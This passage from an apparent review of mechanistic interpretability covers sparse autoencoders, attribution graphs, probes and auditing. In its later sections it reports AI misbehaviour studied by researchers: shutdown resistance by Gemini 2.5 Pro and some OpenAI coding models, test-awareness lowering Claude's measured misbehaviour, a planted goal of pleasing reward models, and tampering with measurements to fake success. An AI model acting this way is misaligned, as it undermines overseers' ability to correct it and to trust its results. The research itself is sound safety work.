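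In Redwood's causal scrubbing, a wrong claim about what a component computes can lower the score. These percentages don't depend on any such claim, so a researcher could label every feature at random without changing them. They test whether the dictionary preserves the information the model uses, not whether anyone understands the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one feature for each possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly but have no structure. Like the explanation that treats a whole network as one node, it would recover 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

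To test understanding, researchers would compute each feature's strength from its written explanation instead of from the model. Bricken and colleagues considered this but estimated that a straightforward version with 100,000 features would cost $12,500–25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues tried a cheaper version on GPT-2 small, using explanations made of short token patterns with wildcards. This explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens would, but that is a weak baseline.

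Labels can be much less accurate than the features they describe. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly on a common automated test because the score depends mostly on whether the label covers the cases where the feature is active, and false alarms lower it only a little. Gao and colleagues expected such errors to become more serious as dictionaries grew and features became more specific.

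In the dialogue, Greenblatt had raised a similar concern about neurons that respond to French text. There may be many of them, and they can't all be doing the same thing, so much of what each contributes probably comes from behaviour that the label "French" doesn't capture. He cited feature splitting as evidence, although he also counted dictionary learning as good news for the field.

Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million features and reconstructed one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. But that score is measured against zeroing the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. The team preferred to compare training compute. Training a model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction substituted would take 10% of the compute GPT-4 had used. The argument for 99%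 makes the same kind of conversion and reaches the same conclusion about high percentages. An explanation that used labels in place of the features' real strengths would almost certainly do worse.

The 10% figure comes from 2024 and applies to a single layer. Later methods replaced much more of the model at once. Google DeepMind's negative results on practical tasks later suggested that a better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more useful.

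### Circuits that include the error

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features as the parts of a circuit. They kept the reconstruction error ε as a separate term, so that the sum is always exact:

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

Each feature and each error term is a node of the circuit. The model runs exactly as before, but researchers can now intervene on a single feature, or on everything the dictionary missed at one place in the model.

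The team studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. It paired prompts such as "The parents" with versions that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. It estimated the effect of patching each node by averaging gradients over ten steps, much as EAP-IG does, and kept the nodes with large effects.

On average over four sentence structures, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison has two weaknesses. An error node is a whole vector and may carry far more than a neuron can, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. They also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the activations, including those of the residual stream, and researchers generally don't expect residual stream coordinates to have clear meanings. The title of *Language Model Circuits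 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* states a rival view, that circuits can be small even when the units are neurons.

Error nodes show where an explanation is incomplete. Redwood's score of 72% for the bracket checker showed that something was missing, but not where. An error node belongs to a particular layer and token position, and researchers can measure its effect by removing it. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method for selecting nodes. The errors were only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, so a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the model's performance.

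To understand one circuit in detail, the team raised its threshold until 86 nodes remained. The circuit handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help move the information about the subject's number there. The circuit was small enough for the team to label every node and understand the algorithm, but it left out most of the behaviour. Its faithfulness was only 0.21, far below what the average for the four structures would suggest for a circuit of this size.

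### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders instead of autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP layer will output from what the layer reads. It therefore replaces the layer's computation with features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The method has five steps:

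1. Train the transcoder and substitute it for all the MLP layers. The result is the replacement model.
2. For the chosen prompt, add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. Also fix the attention patterns and the LayerNorm scaling at their real values.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation times a weight.
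4. Remove nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This is called pruning.
5. Group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

Step 2 makes the interactions between features linear, so each feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error node. A sixth of its input is then unexplained, and the graph shows this share along with the others.

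With its error terms included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so this agreement isn't evidence for the graph. A real test is to run the replacement model without the error terms. For an 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The remaining error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features.

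Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Suppose a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output, and the two features and the output each receive 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

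On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer version needs fewer steps between the prompt and the output, so errors have fewer chances to build up. It may gain this advantage by misrepresenting the model. On a prompt about capitals, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another through several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

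Pruning typically removed about nine in ten nodes and lowered the behaviour explained by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The published diagrams, which are the part people actually read, are simpler still. They leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". This is a sensible way to communicate a finding, but because of these omissions, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much the diagrams explain.

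### What the graphs revealed

The simplest example is from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", along with a shortcut that skipped the middle step. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to produce its answer.

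When the model added 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. The routes combine to give 95. When the team suppressed features for numbers ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for 9 should then have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph had correctly separated the last digit from the rest, but it didn't predict the exact effect of changing one part.

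More systematic tests gave similar results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over many layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for individual links than for long chains.

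Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that the published cases are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a rough judgment by the method's inventors and has no direct relation to a loss-recovered score. But the circuit papers of 2021 and 2022 lacked this kind of estimate. Reporting one partly answers Greenblatt's complaint that papers made researchers seem to understand more than they did.

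The failures were often easy to recognise. Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software. The model refused, but the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. A circuit shown without its error nodes could have looked complete.

Other gaps don't show up as errors. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and then repeats "Aunt". The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again, but not that a head had found it by matching "Aunt". Researchers had explained this matching in 2021, and the team conceded that its new method might be a kind of regression in this respect.

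In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that makes the graphs for models with public weights. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the work.

### Induction heads in terms of features

Luger and colleagues returned to attention heads with HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head does across ordinary text and uses features to explain individual cases. If the contents of two positions are sums of features, the attention score between them is a sum over pairs of features, one from the current position and one from the earlier one. The largest terms show what the head is matching.

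In Claude 3.5 Haiku, heads in early layers often performed literal induction, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. One attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The standard explanation fails here because the two words don't match as tokens, but the head was doing something very similar to induction with features. The largest feature pair joined a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, or positions in two lists.

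Redwood's team and Olsson and colleagues had both seen signs of looser induction in 2022. Features let researchers identify what such heads match and see that only the matching is loose, since the copying is literal. But HeadVis studied a different model and didn't measure loss recovered, so its results don't show that a feature-based explanation would recover more loss than the standard explanation (35%) or Redwood's revision (86%).

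The tool also revealed relationships that are not visible in the tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in a middle layer attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity onto that "a". When the team changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fitted a pattern in which the head avoids attending between places that belong together. In 98% of 185 invented sentences listing five cities, one of them foreign, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

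On ordinary text, though, the same pattern was hard to find. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and Luger and colleagues concluded that they had isolated only part of what it does. For the head that joins the two halves of a year, features and attention patterns both suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attends strongly only up to 1986. Better units made it easier to form a hypothesis, but the team still had to try the years one after another to discover this limit.

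### Features of the data or of the computation

In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that a readable feature may describe the data instead of the model's computation. Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw an animal from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But those layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. They would draw a unicorn if given the right fifty numbers, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

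The objection is that an autoencoder could produce a list of animals and miss the variables that explain the drawing. The fifty numbers are useful because they can take almost any combination of values, so all of them may be active at once. The training objective penalises descriptions like this and favours features that are usually off.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that the example suits a network with one task better than a language model with many. A language model might use the height of an animal in one text, the mood of a Latin verb in another and the position in a piece of computer code in a third. It rarely uses all of these together, and it has too few dimensions to give each its own. So even if variables are used densely within a task, they are used sparsely across all text. The dictionary also has limited room, and fifty features that are active together take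 up less of it than a thousand features for separate animals. This gives the autoencoder some incentive to learn the right variables.

This is a good reason to expect some sparse structure in language models, but the last step of the argument depends on the dictionary being small. A larger dictionary has more room for separate features for individual animals. Ameisen and colleagues found something like this when they collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but their features may therefore also be further from the variables the model uses.

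Interventions don't show that a feature is a single variable in the model's computation either. Bricken and colleagues argue that if changing a feature has a sensible effect on the output, the feature must reflect the model and not just the data, because the autoencoder is trained without information about what the rest of the model does with an activation. Such an effect does show that the model uses the direction. But in Bushnaq's example, activating "giraffe" would also produce a giraffe, because it would set all fifty numbers to suitable values. Similarly, replacing "Texas" with "California" shows that the model represents which state is involved, but not that "Texas" is a single variable.

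Addition may be an example of this ambiguity. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, describe numbers inside language models with a few periodic components, like the hands of several clocks. Keeping only these components preserves much of the ability to add. The transcoder represents similar information with many features for particular digits and ranges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones could be side effects of the periodic structure. One response to such doubts is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

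### Autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any readable features in it must come from the text or the architecture. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. Samuel Marks reported a similar test on Pythia-70M in the discussion of Bushnaq's comment. Most features were active on more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern. Both tests suggested that training creates much of the structure that autoencoders find.

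Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain each one, then use the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, explanations of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, the team gave every occurrence of a token a new random code, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations. The scores then fell almost to chance.

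The high scores make sense because a random network still gives each token a consistent code, and much of that information survives as it passes through the layers. A feature that is active on one word is easy to explain correctly, but the explanation doesn't describe anything the model has learned.

In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features should, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that features from trained models are artefacts. They recommend that researchers compare their results with those from random networks and measure how abstract the features are, since an average explanation score can miss the difference.

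Loss recovered doesn't work for this comparison because a random network's loss is very high whether it runs on its own activations or on the autoencoder's reconstructions.

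## 2023–2026: Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Automated search and sparse features gave researchers new things to score, but it was unclear what a score of 80% or 98% would allow them to do. From 2023, some researchers stopped asking how much of a model they had explained and began asking whether looking inside it helps with a practical task, such as catching deception, more than simpler methods do.

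### Redwood's tests and its demand for baselines

Redwood turned to such comparisons in the year it gave up on detailed explanations. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptical side listed achievements that would impress them:

- Someone trains a model to write in a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code. Researchers use the model's internals to work out the condition and write a text that triggers it.
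- Researchers explain a chat model's refusals well enough to write requests that look innocent but make it refuse.
- Someone builds several models, only some of which use a particular algorithm, and simple questioning can't tell them apart. Researchers find out which ones use it.

An explanation that recovers 30% of the loss could pass these tests when one that recovers 95% fails. Nanda thought the sad-tone test might be feasible with good sparse autoencoders. The sceptics said they would be shocked if anyone managed to explain refusals.

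They also wanted researchers to check, for every success, whether they could have learned the same facts with simpler methods, such as just playing with the model or training a linear probe. They were willing to support interpretability for a while even if it lost these comparisons. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and don't need to understand what the activations mean.

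Oliver Habryka, another participant, suggested asking a model an innocuous question and checking whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. The sceptics replied that a probe trained to detect deception would do this better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, though he would trust a sparse autoencoder feature somewhat more if one existed.

Greenblatt pressed the point in the comments, asking why one wouldn't just train a probe on labelled examples if a rough notion of truth or sentiment is good enough. A feature chosen from a dictionary is useful only if the choice adds information that those examples don't already provide.

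### Measurement tampering

Redwood had already built a benchmark for a problem where the correct labels are missing. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) consider an AI system that manipulates several measurements at once to make a failed task look successful. For example, a coding model might force its tests to pass instead of fixing the code.

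In their simplest dataset, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a "robber" and a "protector" each make changes. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the description. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

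The classifier gets a trusted set of examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which some are wrong. It has to separate real successes from faked ones without any examples labelled as fake. Roger and colleagues score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

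One of Roger and colleagues' methods uses failed tampering. If two measurements are positive and one is negative, something has probably interfered. They trained a probe to recognise such inconsistent cases, then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed.

| Dataset | What the classifier has to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
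| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really meet its profit target | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | The tampering probe clearly beat the baselines but fell short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct, not just whether it passes its tests | Nothing beat the simplest baselines |

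All the leading methods were probes or variants of ordinary fine-tuning. The main experiments show how well these simple methods perform and how much they could be improved on, but not whether they beat detailed explanations, because no circuits or sparse autoencoders were included. The datasets are also artificial, and no model was trying to evade detection.

### DeepMind tests sparse autoencoders

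In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison of sparse autoencoders and probes. They reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, autoencoders should already let researchers do something they couldn't do before.

The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests. Jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) disguised some of the harmful ones. Other alterations made harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and alterations that weren't in the training data.

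The team expected autoencoders to do well on this last set. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including those that reflect accidental differences between the datasets. A probe limited to a few readable features should have to rely on the relevant concepts, and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

The ordinary linear probe generalized better instead, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

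Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions, though close to the real activations, had lost information that mattered mostly on new kinds of prompt. The team trained another linear probe on these reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the chat-trained autoencoder, this lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.039 on new ones. Given a random pair of new prompts, one harmful and one harmless, this probe would score the harmless one as more harmful about 4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the probe trained on real activations.

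Autoencoders were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found such clues with simpler methods too.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so no autoencoder could have beaten it by a meaningful margin, and this task could show only whether autoencoders matched it. Smith and colleagues also based their decision on earlier work. Kantamneni and Engels had compared linear probes with autoencoder-based ones on many datasets, including some with scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. Other groups had reported disappointing results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge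 from models and to steer their behaviour.

DeepMind's team therefore made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the field had probably put too much effort into the method, but they kept it as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and didn't rule out returning to the fundamental research.

These results also cast doubt on reconstruction scores as a guide to progress. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the team that ran the wider comparison, warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, although newer autoencoders had improved it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.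 Real activations may behave differently, but this shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well using mostly wrong features.

### Were these the wrong tasks?

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind *Sparse Feature Circuits*, thought DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers based on a few sensible concepts generalise better. He took the result as evidence against that idea, which he had seen no strong reason to believe beforehand. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he argued, a probe that used only a few of them might still not generalise better. He was glad researchers were trying practical applications but disappointed by their choice of tasks, since few gave interpretability a realistic chance of adding anything.

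Marks also thought people were drawing too narrow a lesson, because an ordinary classifier that does a job as well as an interpretability method reduces the need for interpretability in general, not just for sparse autoencoders.

Nanda answered that the experiment was only one reason for his change of mind. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them shouldn't have been so hard. In his view, a large gap on detecting harmful intent also counted against autoencoders, whatever caused it, because developers want to detect it. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

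Marks had described a more suitable kind of task in the 2023 discussion. Suppose a model represents both "this is true" and "humans believe this", and the two agree on every example people can label. A probe trained on those labels may learn either one. Even a rough idea of how the model computes each feature could help tell them apart, for instance if only one depends on features for social reasoning.

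Greenblatt found this plausible but listed ways it could fail. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear boundary between the real ones and the rest. The connections might be too diffuse to understand. Or the model might have no prominent feature for truth in the situations that matter.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* had included a small test of this idea. A classifier had learned to rely on gender when predicting people's professions from short biographies. The team read the features' labels to pick out those related to gender and removed them, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Later, the much simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones. But he still believed that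 interpretability could solve problems of this kind, where almost no other method would be likely to work.

His argument is persuasive about DeepMind's task, where the team had the reliable labels for harmful intent that a probe needs. It applies less to measurement tampering, where the whole difficulty is that such labels are missing, yet simple probes still made progress. Interpretability could therefore be useful where suitable labels are missing, but researchers still have to show that it does better than simpler methods.

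### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether researchers can find a flaw or hidden goal in a model without being told what it is. One team trains it into the model, and other teams investigate.

Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders used in training, even where users wouldn't want it. Three of four teams discovered the goal. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not discover the goal.

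No team had to explain most of the model, or even how it carried out its goal. This fits a view Marks had held for some time, that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

But the game gives weaker support to interpretability than the result suggests. The training data included documents that described the planted behaviour, and searching for text with a relevant meaning was a good way to find them. Marks counted this among the strong baselines that had lowered his estimate of interpretability's value. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, similarly said that some of the winning solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search", and that it was unclear whether they would work on a goal that a model had developed without anyone planting it. The team still considered the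 game valuable.

### The pragmatic programme

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this way of working into a general programme. Nanda's team announced that they had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. A project should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, which they call a North Star. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should show progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

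The team explained the change partly by their experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they had worked on improving the trade-off between loss recovered and the number of active features. They knew that a perfect score would be excellent and very unlikely, but they couldn't say what a better imperfect score meant. They felt they had learned far more from trying to put autoencoders to use. They argued that attempts at full reverse-engineering should also be judged by what they achieve on tasks.

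Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, but mostly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations, and subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

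The example shows that partial understanding can help with an actual safety test, but the 8% figure warrants caution because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it could have caused some of what the researchers observed. Google DeepMind considered this unlikely but said it was important to check.

In another case, researchers investigated a model's behaviour without needing to look inside it. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read its written reasoning, and the model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation doesn't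 cover every model.

The team now defines interpretability as any method that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour, a definition they acknowledge is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Success under the programme is therefore not always evidence that circuits or features are useful.

A proxy task can still test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model behaves deceptively, they can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. The prediction should be about behaviour, not just features, because researchers can correctly predict that changing one feature will activate another without understanding the model.

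### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Some critics think these tests will favour the wrong research. The 2026 post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers put extra effort into studying a model's internals and then have to compete with methods that don't require it. On this view, the projects that survive will be those that beat the baseline, whether or not they produce any understanding. The examples include methods that translate activations into written descriptions. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the description may be made up.

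Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's large sparse autoencoders, replied to DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that full understanding was still a viable goal and that it makes it much easier to work out what is happening in a model. Under DeepMind's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can predict the practical benefits of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its effects within ten years. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. DeepMind's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

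Greenblatt's earlier worry that dangerous behaviour may come from the part of a model nobody has explained is a harder problem for the pragmatic approach. A practical test reveals this only if the task happens to depend on that part. DeepMind's team believe that clear structure drives the main features of a model's behaviour, but that a long tail of messier rules also affects performance. They think recent successes came from the clear structure and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. They also note that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error isn't just noise.

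More auditing games may not settle the matter. The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* saw a dilemma in testing whether a method can find scheming. If the people who plant the flaw are limited to ordinary training, the flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. If they are allowed any method, they can design the flaw to defeat the tools, and even a tool that would catch a real schemer may fail.

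Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal that nobody planted, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit catches 90% of such goals, the chance falls to about 1%. If it catches 90% of planted goals but only 30% of natural ones, the chance falls only to about 7%. The auditing games measure only the rate for planted goals. Nobody can measure the rate for natural goals, which is the one that matters when auditing a real model, without a collection of natural cases.

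This objection matters much less when an audit finds something, since one convincing example is enough. DeepMind's team accept incomplete understanding and are willing to ignore the messy rules or try to limit their effects, although nobody has yet shown how to limit the effects of rules they don't understand.

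## Attempts at near-complete explanation since 2023

While DeepMind's team settled for partial understanding, other researchers kept trying to explain nearly everything that a network, or one part of it, does. They have come closest in small networks trained on a single mathematical task.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. The small transformers that learn this task are the standard example of networks that researchers understand, and the explanation held up quite well when one researcher put it through a test similar to causal scrubbing. The network works in three steps:

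1. It turns each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Each pair gives the position of a clock hand that goes round k times in 113 steps.
2. It combines the two inputs into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For the cosine, this uses the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies.

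For the right answer, every cosine is 1. At frequency k = 1, the cosine for the next number is 0.998, so that frequency alone barely separates the two. At k = 40, the cosine for the next number is −0.61. Adding the cosines from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

This left a gap in step 2, because the MLP has to multiply, but each neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero. The original analysis checked the MLP on every possible input and confirmed that its output looked like the required products, but didn't explain how the MLP computed them. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4, whose difference is xy.

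Further work found that the MLP approximates an integral. Adding cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ) gives a multiple of cos(θ + φ), where θ = w(a + b)/2, so a neuron can get this quantity by addition alone. Each neuron has its own phase φ and contributes to the score of c in proportion to cos(2φ + wc). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons is close to a multiple of

∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) · cos(2φ + wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

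taken over a full turn. This is the score in step 3. Each neuron supplies one thin slice of the area under a curve, so studying the neurons one at a time would not reveal what they compute together.

Even in a network this simple, researchers proposed several explanations of one layer before they found the real computation. Toy models trained on algorithmic tasks like this one are still the only networks where anyone can definitively say that a feature is a true unit of the computation rather than a convenient way of sorting the inputs.

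### Turning an explanation into a proof

Scrubbing tests an explanation by putting random values in place of the parts considered irrelevant. A proof is a stricter test because it must hold even for the worst values those parts could take. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that small transformers reach at least a certain accuracy.

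The models had one attention head and no MLP. Each model read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the weight the head gives it by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head puts about 53% of its attention on the 50.

There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run the model on all of them. That proves the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding. The explanation allows shorter proofs, for instance by showing that success on some inputs guarantees success on many others. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof on 151 models. These are four of them:

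| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's three routes to the output and check a smaller set of inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third cuts computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Some of the shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

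Shorter proofs give looser bounds because of small errors that the explanation leaves out. One matrix determines how strongly the head attends from one number to another. Its main pattern, which reflects only the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But this matrix is a product of several others, and a shorter proof would simplify each of those separately. The proof must then allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way, which gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

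For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case, when all the signs match, they add up to 1. A proof that rules out the worst case has to explain why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues could do this only by multiplying out the matrices, which defeats the purpose of a short proof. They suspected that there is often no short explanation a person could understand.

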